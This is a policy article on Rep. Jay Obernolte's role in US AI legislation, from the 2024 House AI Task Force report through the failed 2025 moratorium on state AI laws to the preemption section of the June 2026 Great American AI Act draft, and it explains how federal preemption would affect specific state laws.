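# Jay Obernolte, the House AI Task Force report and the drafting of federal AI preemption law

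## The House AI Task Force and what its 2024 report said about federal and state roles

Jay Obernolte, a Republican member of the United States House of Representatives from California, has led much of the chamber's work on artificial intelligence (AI) since 2024. Much of that work concerns which AI rules should come from Congress and which the states may write for themselves. Congress has passed no general statute on AI, but some states have passed their own laws, including Colorado, whose legislature approved a broad one in May 2024. Many technology companies and free-market groups complain of a growing "patchwork" of state rules and want Congress to override it. Civil liberties groups mostly want Congress to leave the states room to protect people.

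Obernolte's main bills on the subject date from 2026. The Office of Jay Obernolte lists the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft (text that sponsors publish for comment before introducing it), and the FRONTIER Act, both with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They followed the report of a bipartisan House task force that Obernolte led through 2024 with Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. Its members spent most of a year on AI policy, and their recommendation on overriding state law was to study the issue.

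### Obernolte's training and committee seats

Obernolte holds an engineering degree from Caltech, a master's in artificial intelligence from the University of California, Los Angeles, and a doctorate in public administration from California Baptist University, according to The Conference Board's *Rep. Jay Obernolte*. He is the only member of Congress with a graduate degree in AI, according to The Ripon Society's *Obernolte, Bera Discuss Future of AI* (2025). He earned the master's in 1997, long before the methods behind today's language models were developed, but it has given him more credibility on the subject than most of his colleagues have.

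Obernolte also founded FarSight Studios, a video game developer, in 1988, and stepped back from running it day to day in 2013 to concentrate on the California State Assembly, according to a hostile profile, Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026). He served in the Assembly from 2014 to 2020 and entered Congress in January 2021. As an assemblyman, he championed a major data privacy measure, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Leader Obernolte to Steer Policy Push in Incoming Congress* (2025), so he has written technology law at both the state and federal levels.

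Obernolte's most relevant committee seat is on Energy and Commerce. *Jay Obernolte*, a profile from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, places him on three of its subcommittees, including Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade. He also sits on the Budget Committee and chairs the research subcommittee of the Science Committee. House rules give Energy and Commerce jurisdiction over interstate and foreign commerce generally. AI companies sell the same model in every state, so a federal law regulating them, or limiting what states may require of them, would rest mainly on Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce among the states. Such a bill therefore goes to Energy and Commerce, whose members can rewrite it or decline to advance it. The Science Committee also has some jurisdiction, chiefly over research and technical standards. The task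 force's members could only advise the committees.

### What preemption can do to a state law

Federal law preempts, or displaces, state law when Congress says so or when the two conflict. Preemption rests on the Supremacy Clause of the Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land". Much of the argument over AI comes from people using the word "preemption" for quite different arrangements.

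In a hypothetical case, a state requires AI developers to report serious incidents within 24 hours, and Congress then passes a law that allows them 15 days.

If Congress adds nothing about state law, the state's deadline may well stand, because a developer can obey both rules by reporting within a day. A court could still strike the deadline down if the judges concluded that Congress had picked 15 days for a reason, such as letting engineers find out what went wrong before they report it, and that the shorter deadline defeats that purpose. Nobody can be sure how a court would rule, so drafters who care about the outcome write the answer into the statute.

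Congress might set a floor, a federal minimum standard that leaves states free to require more. A state's 24-hour reporting rule would survive because it is stricter than the federal 15-day deadline. If a state allowed 30 days, its developers would still have to file the federal report by day 15.

A ceiling is a federal standard that states may not exceed. Under a ceiling, the 24-hour rule no longer applies, and 15 days becomes the deadline everywhere. Companies that operate nationally tend to like ceilings because they can use one compliance process for all fifty states. But if Congress sets the standard too low, states cannot set a stricter one.

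A moratorium bans states from making or enforcing laws on a subject for a set period, whether or not a federal rule replaces them. In the example, the state could not enforce its 24-hour deadline during that period. Developers would still have to report within 15 days, but only because Congress also passed that rule. If Congress had passed only the moratorium, they would have no deadline. Once the period ended, the state could enforce its rule again.

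Congress can also attach a sunset, a date on which a provision expires unless Congress renews it. The effect depends on which provision expires. If the ceiling expires after five years but the federal reporting duty does not, the 24-hour rule returns and developers face both deadlines. If the duty expires but the ceiling stays, states cannot require reports that the federal government no longer requires, which is hard to distinguish from a moratorium.

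### How the task force worked

Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, set up the task force on 20 February 2024 and appointed twelve members each. The Office of Speaker Mike Johnson (2024) said the task force would seek to produce guiding principles, recommendations and "bipartisan policy proposals". The Bipartisan House Task Force on Artificial Intelligence (2024) reported that its 24 members came from twenty committees and heard from more than one hundred experts: business leaders, officials, engineers, academics and legal scholars.

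The task force held 25 hearings and roundtables over ten months, according to Bloomberg Government. Obernolte dropped the custom of running meetings by seniority and party, and hosted the members for dinner at his home on Capitol Hill. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat on the party's left, called the setting "pretty collaborative". Darrell Issa, a California Republican, said Obernolte had not pushed his own conclusions on the others.

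Johnson and Jeffries received the report on 17 December 2024. The Office of Hakeem Jeffries' *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Delivers Report* (2024) described its principles and recommendations but no longer mentioned the promised policy proposals. The members had decided against naming specific bills because they disagreed over language and the effort became counterproductive, according to Axios' *What's next for the House AI report* (2024). They left out even the AI Grand Challenges Act, which Obernolte and Lieu had sponsored together. Obernolte told reporters that not everyone had to agree on everything at once, since "we've got some runway to be able to work through those issues".

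The finished report has 66 findings in 15 chapters, but copies differ on the number of recommendations. Obernolte and Lieu's letter to the House leaders gives 85 in a copy that still has a placeholder for a cover. *Unpacking the Final Report of the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI* (Kudrin, Lorch and Ghaffari-Tabrizi, 2025) repeats that figure, while *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report* (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024) quotes a version with 89.

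ASME's *House Bipartisan Task Force on Artificial Intelligence Report* lists the seven principles that frame the task force's report, two of which directly concern the states. Route Fifty's *House AI Task Force recommends sector-specific regs in final report* (2024) identifies the same two as the report's key ideas.

The task force favored sectoral regulation, in which the agency that already oversees a field also oversees AI in that field. The Food and Drug Administration would oversee AI in medical products, and financial regulators would oversee AI in lending. The members rejected a new AI agency, as the technology trade association NetChoice noted with approval in *The 119th Congress Should Listen to the 118th on AI*. Obernolte thought this approach would work only if the existing agencies had the tools for it, above all shared methods for testing AI systems. He looked to the AI Safety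 Institute, the Commerce Department body since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to provide them, and he made protecting it a priority.

The other principle is incrementalism. At an event on 4 December 2024, covered in Nextgov's *Forthcoming House AI report will call for incremental regulation* (2024), Obernolte called it "foolish" to think that Congress knew enough to regulate AI completely with one bill the following year. He wanted "bite-sized pieces", each aimed at a particular application, and expected later Congresses to keep adding them. By contrast, the European Union had adopted a single broad law, the AI Act, which came into force that summer.

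### The chapter on preemption

At the same event Obernolte previewed the chapter on federal and state law. He said Congress could not preempt everything, because some uses of AI are "very much in the purview of state regulation". But he also said that fifty different sets of rules on which AI systems companies may deploy would damage innovation and hurt entrepreneurs in particular. Obernolte wanted some preemption and was unsure how much. The chapter that 24 members could sign favors preemption less clearly than he did.

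"Federal Preemption of State Law" is the second section of the report, after the one on government use of AI, and is eight pages long. Its legal account is conventional. Baker McKenzie's *Bipartisan House Task Force on AI releases report with AI innovation principles* explains that federal law is the highest authority and prevails where it and state law address the same area and conflict. The members then describe ways Congress could use its power over state AI laws. Kudrin and colleagues list requiring uniform rules in every state, forbidding state action on AI for a time, and setting floors or ceilings, though other forms exist. The bipartisan report thus included a moratorium as a possibility, without endorsing it, in December 2024, months before House Republicans tried to pass one.

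One of the chapter's five findings is that preemption of state AI law "presents complex legal and policy issues that should be considered". This had some use in a debate where people spoke of preemption as if it were simple for Congress to enact. Colorado Politics (2024) quoted the passage for readers in Colorado, which has its own AI law that Congress could preempt.

The members also found that preemption has benefits and drawbacks. The benefit is uniformity, which Obernolte had argued for on 4 December. The drawback is losing state laws, which the members recognised can be more customised and more experimental than national law. A state legislature can try a rule on its own population and repeal it if it works badly, and other states can learn from the result. The members did not decide how much weight to give either consideration.

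The task force members observed that preemption can allow state action subject to a floor or a ceiling. A federal law therefore need not displace all state rules, and someone who favours "a national framework" has not yet said whether the 24-hour rule in the example above would survive.

A fourth finding describes preemption as multifaceted. A single statute can treat different state laws differently. For example, Congress could bar states from exceeding federal rules for testing AI models, let them exceed federal rules on incident reports, and leave in place laws of general applicability, such as those on fraud or negligence, which do not single out AI. Drafters then have to decide which state laws belong in each category, and much of the later fighting has been about those decisions.

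The report also finds that the definitions in a preemption law must be fit for purpose, meaning precise enough that the law displaces the state laws Congress means to displace and no others. If a federal law preempts state regulation of "artificial intelligence" and defines the term to include any software that makes predictions from data, it may displace state rules on credit scoring or insurance pricing that predate current concerns about AI. If the definition covers only the largest general-purpose models, most of the existing patchwork of state laws stays in place. The task force devoted an appendix, "Definitional Challenges of AI", to the difficulty of defining the term.

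The report then makes one recommendation, that Congress commission a study of the federal and state laws and regulations that apply to AI across sectors. In late 2024 people on both sides talked about a patchwork of state AI laws, and a study could help establish how far those laws really conflicted with one another or with what federal agencies already required. The task force may also have recommended a study because its members could not agree on anything further. Both explanations fit what is known of the task force, whose members had already given up on naming bills because they disagreed. A request for a government study of AI laws came only in 2026. In April of that year, Lieu and Obernolte introduced a bill that combined more than twenty bipartisan proposals and acted on many of the report's other recommendations (Office of Ted Lieu, *Reps. Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan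 Bill*, 2026).

### Where the report's principles pull apart

The two principles, sectoral regulation and incrementalism, are hard to reconcile with a broad override of state law. The states' role varies widely by sector. They license doctors and regulate most insurance, for example, while the safety of medical devices is largely a federal matter. Under a sectoral approach, the degree of preemption should vary in the same way. Under an incremental approach, Congress can include a separate preemption clause in each law, so that states lose their rules on a subject only when there is a federal rule on that subject.

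But passing federal rules in small steps takes years, and in the meantime states may legislate on everything Congress has not addressed. This is a problem for Obernolte, who supported small steps and worried about fifty sets of rules in the same speech. A moratorium on state laws is one way to address it. Preemption would be immediate while Congress legislated incrementally, but nobody would regulate the areas that states had to drop and Congress had not yet taken up. The task force members did not choose between these approaches, and it is hard to see how they could have done so from a study of existing laws.

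The members were similarly hesitant in the chapter on data privacy, an issue with which Congress had far more experience. The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and the members described the state laws that fill the gap as a confusing patchwork that leaves businesses uncertain and burdens small ones most. Arguments for a federal ceiling usually start from these premises, but Kudrin and colleagues record only two recommendations from the chapter, to promote access to data in ways that protect privacy and to make privacy laws generally applicable and technology-neutral. As NetChoice pointed out, the members made no recommendation on how far a federal privacy standard should preempt state laws. That makes it less surprising that they did not commit themselves on AI preemption either.

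### How readers took it in December 2024

Business groups welcomed the report in general terms. In *U.S. Chamber Applauds Bipartisan House Task Force Report on AI* (2024), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce praised the findings as close to its own call for a sector-specific, risk-based approach. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) called the report "consensus-driven". Of the fifteen reactions that Iyer and Hendrix collected in the first three days, only five touch on state law.

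Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation gave the reading of the report most favourable to preemption. He wrote that its discussion "highlights the benefits" of replacing the patchwork of state laws with a unified national framework. A joint statement with a colleague shows that Castro already regarded that patchwork as a problem (Omaar, in *House AI Report Lays the Foundation for a Clear, Credible U.S. Vision*). His claim about the report accurately describes half of one finding, and the privacy chapter and Obernolte's own remarks also lend it some support.

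The only action the task force asked for was research. One of its five findings was that preemption has both benefits and drawbacks. The members listed federal floors, which would leave stricter state laws standing, and ceilings, which would not, without ranking one above the other. A "unified national framework" was one of several things Congress might build, and neither the findings nor the recommendation favored it over the others.

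The better evidence against Castro's reading comes from people who wanted the same outcome but did not find it in the report. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute liked the report a good deal, but he listed how to "cut through the growing thicket of state laws" as work still to be done. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, would have had reason to cite the chapter as support, but he wrote that the task force "completely punts" on the issue.

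Advocates of state authority did not claim victory either. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union drew the "simple" lesson from the chapter that federal law should be a floor on which states can build, since overbroad preemption would leave harms unaddressed. Amina Fazlullah of Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children and technology, also asked for a strong federal floor and support for state efforts. Both were arguing for what Congress should do next. The chapter supports them about as much as it supports Castro, because it lists a federal floor alongside all the other options.

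Beyond objecting to the missing recommendation, Thierer argued that without action on preemption the rest of the report might not matter, because states could impose the kind of broad regulation that the task force had advised Congress to avoid. He named Colorado's law as the model and said that a similar bill had almost passed in Connecticut and another was under discussion in Texas. The state patchwork was again his main concern on a podcast, Frazier, Thierer and Patja's *Adam Thierer on the Bipartisan House Task Force on AI's Report* (2024). Obernolte had told reporters that Congress had some time to act, but Thierer expected the states' actions to use up that time in 2025.

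## The failed moratorium and the search for a bipartisan bill, 2025 to spring 2026

Five months after the task force recommended a study, Republicans on the Energy and Commerce Committee voted to stop states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. They put the moratorium into President Trump's "One Big Beautiful Bill", which was moving through reconciliation, a procedure that protects budget legislation from a Senate filibuster, so the bill needed no Democratic votes. Obernolte, who had spent 2024 looking for wording that members of both parties could sign, helped draft the moratorium. Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the committee, said the language came from Obernolte and members of the task force, according to Privacy Daily's *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (2025).

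Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the committee's senior Democrat, tried to strike the moratorium during a 26-hour session that began on 13 May 2025, but lost 24 to 29. Ocasio-Cortez, who had liked the collaborative mood of the task force, said Congress had enacted none of the group's proposals and that a moratorium would ensure more inaction.

### What the moratorium covered

AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) would have barred states and localities from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce for ten years from enactment. States could still have passed such laws. The bill contained no federal rules for AI companies.

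The definitions were broad, despite the task force's warning about loose definitions. An "automated decision system" included any process derived from statistical modeling or data analytics whose score, classification or recommendation materially influenced a human decision. A decades-old credit-scoring formula fit that description.

The moratorium had two main exceptions. The first let states keep enforcing any provision that carries a criminal penalty. House Republicans added it shortly before the floor vote, partly out of concern about child sexual abuse material, a committee spokesperson told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The second covered laws that make AI easier to deploy and do not place special burdens on it. Obernolte relied on this exception when a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general asked Congress to reject the moratorium. He called their claims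 unfounded and said states could still enforce traditional consumer protection law, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025).

The text supports him less clearly than he suggested. To qualify for this exception, a law had to meet all three of its conditions. The law had to have the "primary purpose and effect" of easing the adoption of AI. It could impose no substantive requirement on AI unless federal law did so too, or a general law imposed the same requirement on comparable systems. Any fee had to be reasonable and equally applied. A state fraud statute easily meets the second condition because it treats AI like other systems, but it fails the first because it was not passed to help AI companies. Obernolte could have replied that a fraud statute does not "regulate" AI and so was never under the ban, and a court might well have agreed. But DLA Piper's *Ten-year moratorium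 on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) also described the effect on general laws as uncertain.

In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*, Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed laws that states could no longer enforce under the moratorium. They include Colorado's AI law, bans on rent-setting algorithms, and the right to opt out of automated profiling in seventeen states, including Texas and Tennessee. Victims of sexually explicit deepfakes would lose their right to sue under state law, although prosecutors could still bring charges. States would also be unable to enforce their own rules on how their agencies buy commercial AI. Cantwell opposed the moratorium and chose examples that supported her position, but most of them follow directly from its wording.

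### What Obernolte said for it

Obernolte made his fullest defense of the moratorium at a Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade subcommittee hearing on 21 May 2025, transcribed in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *AI Regulation and the Future of U.S. Leadership* (2026). He was alarmed that state legislators had introduced more than a thousand AI bills in five months. Large companies could cope with that many laws, he said, but "two innovators in a garage" could not. Most bills fail, however, so the number introduced is a poor guide to the burden of laws. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, testified that about half of the state proposals concerned deepfakes.

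He also argued that a moratorium would keep federal AI legislation from failing the way privacy legislation had. Congress had failed to pass a national privacy standard, he said, because states had legislated first, felt "a creative ownership over their frameworks", and then fought any federal law that would displace them. Two Democrats at the hearing, Pallone and Trahan, said instead that Republican leaders had killed a bipartisan privacy bill under pressure from technology companies. If they were right, freezing state law would not have removed the obstacle to a federal law.

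Obernolte also told the hearing, "No one wants this to be 10 years." He would have liked the moratorium to last months, and thought its length would send a message that "everyone needs to be motivated to come to the table". But the text did not end the moratorium early if Congress passed a law, or require Congress to write one. Members who wanted AI rules would have had good reason to bargain, but members and companies content with no rules would have had what they wanted for a decade. Trahan similarly called the moratorium another disincentive for Congress to act.

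In February 2026 Obernolte called the moratorium "a messaging amendment". He said its supporters had never expected it to get out of committee and that he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). The aim had been to show that the federal government "needs to go first" and define which subjects belong to the states.

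This partly matches what he said in 2025, when he already described the ten years as a way to get people to negotiate, but it fits his other statements from that year less well. The privacy argument works only if the ban takes effect and keeps states from building frameworks that they will later defend. Obernolte had also defended the moratorium in committee as a working part of the budget. The same provision gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize its computer systems with AI, and DLA Piper quotes him calling the ban "a necessary term and condition" of that spending. He had a procedural reason to say so, since reconciliation bills may not carry policy unrelated to the budget. He most likely wanted the ban mainly as leverage and would also have been content to see it become law.

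The moratorium went much further than the task force's call for research. In a statement that a colleague read at the hearing, Pallone contrasted the report's caution with a ban that covered any AI or automated decision system and had no accompanying federal bill.

### The Senate rewrite and the 99–1 vote

The House passed the budget bill by 215 to 214 on 22 May. In the Senate the moratorium had to satisfy the Byrd rule, which restricts provisions in a reconciliation bill that are not about the budget. Any senator can object to such a provision. Waiving the rule takes 60 votes, and Republicans had 53 seats. Obernolte's argument about the $500 million was unlikely to meet that test, because a state law on campaign deepfakes has no evident connection to a software upgrade at the Commerce Department.

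Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a funding condition. Under his version of 5 June, states that enforced AI regulations would lose access to federal broadband funds. The law professor Gabriel Weil called the new funding "a fig leaf" in Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* and expected the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, to reject the provision. The parliamentarian accepted it on 22 June, according to Mintz's *Senate Parliamentarian Approves Ted Cruz’s Rewritten 10-Year State AI Law Moratorium* (2025).

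Senators disagreed about how much money was at stake. Under the final version, states that regulated AI would have lost access only to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Cantwell maintained in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025) that Cruz's redrafted language still held the whole $42 billion broadband program "hostage". Few states could give up their share of $42 billion to keep their AI laws, though a large one might give up its share of $500 million.

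A majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to Congress to oppose the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to protect her state's ELVIS Act, which restricts AI imitations of a performer's voice. Over the last weekend of June, she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and exempt some laws on child safety and artists' rights. Critics said that states would still lose any rule that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. On Monday night Blackburn withdrew from the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to remove the whole provision. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 to 1 after four in the morning on 1 July (Brown and O'Brien, 2025, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*).

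Fewer senators objected to preemption than the margin suggests. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban after his deal collapsed, and hours earlier it had seemed that some version might survive. Still, Republican leaders had failed to keep their party united on a bill designed to pass with only Republican votes. Guthrie later said, "We didn't socialize it throughout the Republican conference as well as we should've", according to the IAPP.

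In July, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) wrote that supporters of the moratorium would need either another reconciliation bill or a bipartisan compromise, and thought a compromise particularly unlikely. A compromise would presumably build a federal framework from the 2024 task force report and its Senate counterpart. Republican leaders tried other approaches before Obernolte attempted this one.

### The defense bill, the executive order and the White House framework

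In November 2025 Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, said that Republican leaders were looking to put a ban on enforcing state AI laws into the defense authorization bill. Congress passes that bill every year, so members often attach unrelated measures to it. Trump endorsed the effort the next day and asked Congress for "one Federal Standard" in the defense bill or a separate bill, Quinlan reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). A ban on enforcing state laws would not itself create a federal standard, and Republican leaders had released no text that would. On 2 December Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for preemption, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025).

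Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on 11 December that directed federal agencies to counter state AI laws. The Justice Department was to set up a litigation task force to challenge laws it considered unconstitutional, preempted by existing federal regulations or otherwise unlawful. The Commerce Department was to identify "onerous" state laws and declare states with such laws ineligible for certain broadband money, much as Cruz had proposed. The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models, and the Federal Trade Commission was to explain when its authority to police deception overrides state law.

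A president cannot repeal state laws by executive order, so these measures depended on courts and on powers that agencies already had. *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Jung, 2026) reports that only the Justice Department had met its deadline by late June 2026. The department created its task force on 9 January and had an early success in Colorado, where Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block the state's AI law. The department joined the case in April, the state's attorney general agreed to pause enforcement, and a federal court blocked it days later. But Jung points out that lawsuits challenge one law at a time, and the challenger has to win each one.

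The order mattered to Obernolte because it listed kinds of state law to be spared: those on child safety, data centers and computing infrastructure, state governments' own procurement of AI, and other topics to be decided later. Obernolte said in February that the list was "very helpful" because it might give people "some comfort" that states would keep a role. The list was also a retreat from the moratorium he had helped to write, which would have stopped states from enforcing many rules on their own purchases of AI.

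Trump also told two advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, to develop a national policy for preempting state laws, according to ArcaMax. They produced a four-page framework, which the White House released on 20 March 2026. In it, the White House asked Congress to "preempt state AI laws that impose undue burdens", as quoted by Jung, but left Congress to decide which burdens were undue. It also opposed "open-ended liability" for AI companies, according to Roll Call's *White House AI framework calls for preemption of state laws* (2026). Blackburn, who had done most to defeat the moratorium, released her own draft that month. It would preempt state laws that conflicted with its provisions, so her objection to the moratorium was not to preemption itself.

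### Obernolte's draft and his party's leaders

By early February 2026 Obernolte was writing a bill that combined preemption with federal regulation, including safety checks on advanced models. *US Representative Obernolte calls for 'hub and spoke' AI legislation* (Whitford, 2026) reports that he described it as a "hub and spoke" bill that let each sector have its own rules, and said it would preempt state AI laws that regulate interstate commerce. That category needed a clearer definition, since nearly every commercial AI model is used across state lines.

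Obernolte now wanted Congress to preempt state laws and pass federal rules "at the same time in the same piece of legislation". He said that preemption without a federal framework amounted to no regulation, and that he didn't "blame people for being uncomfortable with that". Democrats had told him much the same the previous May. Senior AI lobbyists had also come to agree, after two attempts to block state laws with only Republican votes had failed, according to *The Hill Republican who could get a deal on AI* (2026).

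The same month, he and Brian Babin, the Texas Republican who chairs the Science Committee, asked the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to review federal and state AI laws. The review resembled the study the task force had recommended fourteen months earlier. But Obernolte was already drafting his bill and did not wait for the review's findings.

It is less clear how much Energy and Commerce leaders shared in the drafting. Guthrie and Obernolte did work together on the moratorium. Obernolte supplied language, Guthrie put it in the committee's part of the budget bill, and both argued for it. Guthrie was still defending the moratorium in late June 2025, when he also called for a national standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025).

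Their statements about a fuller bill mostly express intentions. At the May 2025 hearing, Guthrie's deputy read remarks on his behalf saying the committee was focused on creating a national framework. Gus Bilirakis of Florida, who chairs the subcommittee, said that Obernolte was "working really hard on getting legislation done as soon as possible", but did not say that he or Guthrie was writing the bill with him. On the day the White House released its framework, Guthrie joined Speaker Johnson, Scalise, Babin and Judiciary Committee chair Jim Jordan in promising to act on it, according to the House Judiciary Committee's *House Will Work to Implement National AI Framework* (2026). That promise commits them to the White House's proposal but does not show whether they would accept Obernolte's.

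In *The Hill Republican who could get a deal on AI*, four technology industry representatives said anonymously that party leaders had stifled Obernolte's influence and left him out of the push on the defense bill. They wanted a deal and saw him as the best person to get it, so they had an interest in complaining. His spokesman said he remained fully engaged with the leadership, and Johnson's office said it would build consensus through the committees. But Scalise had told reporters in January that America should keep its edge "by innovating — not by regulating", which left little room for the safety checks in Obernolte's draft. A senior Republican aide called the task force report "somewhat outdated".

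On 15 April, House Republicans elected Obernolte chair of their policy committee by voice vote after his only opponent withdrew (McCarthy and Hill, 2026, *House Republicans tap Obernolte for policy role*). The post gave him a place in the party leadership but did not secure the leaders' support for his bill.

### Why most Democrats held back

Obernolte also needed a Democratic partner and had been looking for one for months. He held talks with Sam Liccardo of California early in 2026, but they ended without an agreement. "Jay is open-minded, but he has constraints on his side of the aisle", Liccardo said in *The Democrat who thinks she can land an AI deal with Republicans* (2026). A Democrat who accepted preemption might negotiate federal safeguards with Obernolte and then see Republican leaders remove them. The fate of the privacy bill made this a reasonable fear. Some Democrats also doubted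 that the Trump administration would enforce a federal law even if Congress passed a good one, a concern Pallone had raised at the 2025 hearing.

Lieu was the most obvious partner, and he and Obernolte introduced their broad AI bill together in April 2026. But Lieu blamed the White House for leading the industry "down a bad path" and described Scalise as very opposed to any federal legislation. He was also helping to run a commission that Jeffries, the Democratic leader, had set up to write the party's AI framework. Its members were preparing for the next Congress, when they hoped to control the House, and had little reason to settle for weaker terms a few months before the midterm elections. Lieu said he had not been briefed on Trahan's talks with Obernolte.

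### What moved Trahan

Trahan had been one of the moratorium's sharpest critics. At the 2025 hearing she called it an "unprecedented giveaway to the tech industry". But in the same remarks she agreed that a patchwork of state laws was bad for innovation, business and consumers, and she later told the hearing that Congress had the means to pass a national framework with strong protections. She and Obernolte already agreed that there should be a federal law, but disagreed about overriding the states before one existed.

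Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Anthropic's announcement of its Mythos model in April 2026 led her to support a bill. Mythos had unprecedented cyber capabilities, and Bullock credits it with changing minds in the Trump administration as well. The model is relevant to preemption because AI that can help attackers break into computer systems is a national security problem, and states have much less capacity than federal agencies to deal with it.

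The timing fits Trahan's account. By May she was meeting Obernolte privately and had become more serious about a deal over the previous three weeks. In the interview quoted in *The Democrat who thinks she can land an AI deal with Republicans*, she did not mention Mythos but expressed a similar worry. If a catastrophe came, or people lost their jobs to AI, she did not want to tell constituents that Democrats had been "waiting until we had the gavels", meaning control of the committees. Ambition also played a part, as Trahan was seeking a higher post in the Democratic leadership. A successful deal would help her, but giving too much away could lose her the support of colleagues. A senior Democrat was already complaining anonymously about members "undermining the caucus's position on AI".

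Neither Obernolte nor Trahan would discuss terms, and Obernolte would not confirm that they were talking. But people familiar with the talks said in May that a deal might preempt AI safety laws like those of California and New York, which require leading developers to disclose information about the risks of new models. Massachusetts state legislators Michael Moore and Tricia Farley-Bouvier had written to Trahan in April that they did not oppose a federal framework but did not want it to undermine existing state laws, such as those on data privacy. Trahan called her later conversation with them productive and declined to rule out preemption. Moore had still not seen a draft, and said he did not necessarily trust the Trump administration to carry out such a law responsibly.

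## The Great American AI Act draft of June 2026

On 4 June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan published the result of their talks, a 269-page discussion draft titled the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The draft would override state laws on how companies develop AI models for three years and would give the largest developers new federal safety duties. Two Republicans, Scott Franklin of Florida and Erin Houchin of Indiana, and two Democrats, Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia and Scott Peters of California, joined in the release. Days earlier, Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. That made federal safety rules less awkward for a Republican to propose than they had been in March.

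### What Section 121 would bar

Section 121, the preemption provision, would bar states and localities from establishing, keeping or enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". The 2025 moratorium would have barred only enforcement.

"Development" means what a developer does with a model before deploying it: setting training objectives, training the model, fine-tuning it (further training that adapts it to a task), and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. Deploying a model means making it available to use, copy or combine with other software. The draft sets no minimum model size, and a company that fine-tunes somebody else's model counts as the developer of the new version. The clause therefore covers far more companies than the few that train the largest models.

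The draft would preserve state laws of general applicability and common-law remedies, such as suits over negligence or defective products. States could still regulate anything that happens "upon or after" deployment, including how companies distribute, offer or use AI products. State attorneys general could also use the enforcement powers the draft gives them.

The preemption would end three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. The sections on safety frameworks, audits and CAISI would expire on the same day. Preemption would begin immediately, but large developers would have a year to publish their frameworks and hire auditors. For much of that year, California could not enforce its own framework requirement, and the federal one might not yet bind anyone.

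### Which state laws would fall

The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) lists laws that the draft would "federalize", "preempt" or "preserve". Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the bill text has no separate procedure for federalizing a law. A federalized law is one that the draft would preempt and replace with a similar federal law.

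California's AB 2013, which requires developers of any size to post summaries of their training data, is the easiest law to classify. Choosing and using training data is development, so the draft's text supports the office's view that the law would be preempted. No equivalent requirement would replace it. The office presents this as a benefit to start-ups and open-source developers, who would no longer have to comply.

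The office also lists part of California's SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. This is surprising because a watermark goes on content that a released product makes for a user, and the draft protects state laws on the "offering, or use" of AI products. The office may have reasoned that developers have to build watermarking in before release, but the same is true of most safety features, so this reasoning would treat many product rules as development rules.

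The federalized laws are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, which the Illinois legislature had only just passed. All three require large developers to explain how they manage catastrophic risk. The draft counts a decision about whether a model is safe enough to release as development, so its text clearly covers that part of the state laws, but it covers their incident reporting less clearly. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, while the draft would allow 15 days, as California does. Trahan's office clearly intends 15 days to be the rule everywhere. But if an incident involves a model already on the market, New York could argue that its deadline regulates events after deployment and therefore stands.

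The draft could preserve or preempt a chatbot law, depending on what the law requires. A state that requires companies to tell users they are talking to a machine is regulating how companies offer a product, and both the text and the office's document preserve such a law. The Future of Privacy Forum agrees that this kind of law would be easier to save, but is less sure about laws that require a company to retrain or redesign its model to comply. Bullock puts Idaho's Conversational AI Safety Act and many other child safety laws in this doubtful group.

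Bullock also names laws missing from the office's list that he thinks a court would almost certainly strike down. One is the part of a Texas law that forbids developing an AI system with the intention of producing child sexual abuse material. The office says laws on such material would survive, which is true of general criminal laws. But the Texas provision would be hard to classify as a general law because it singles out AI development.

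### What developers would have to do

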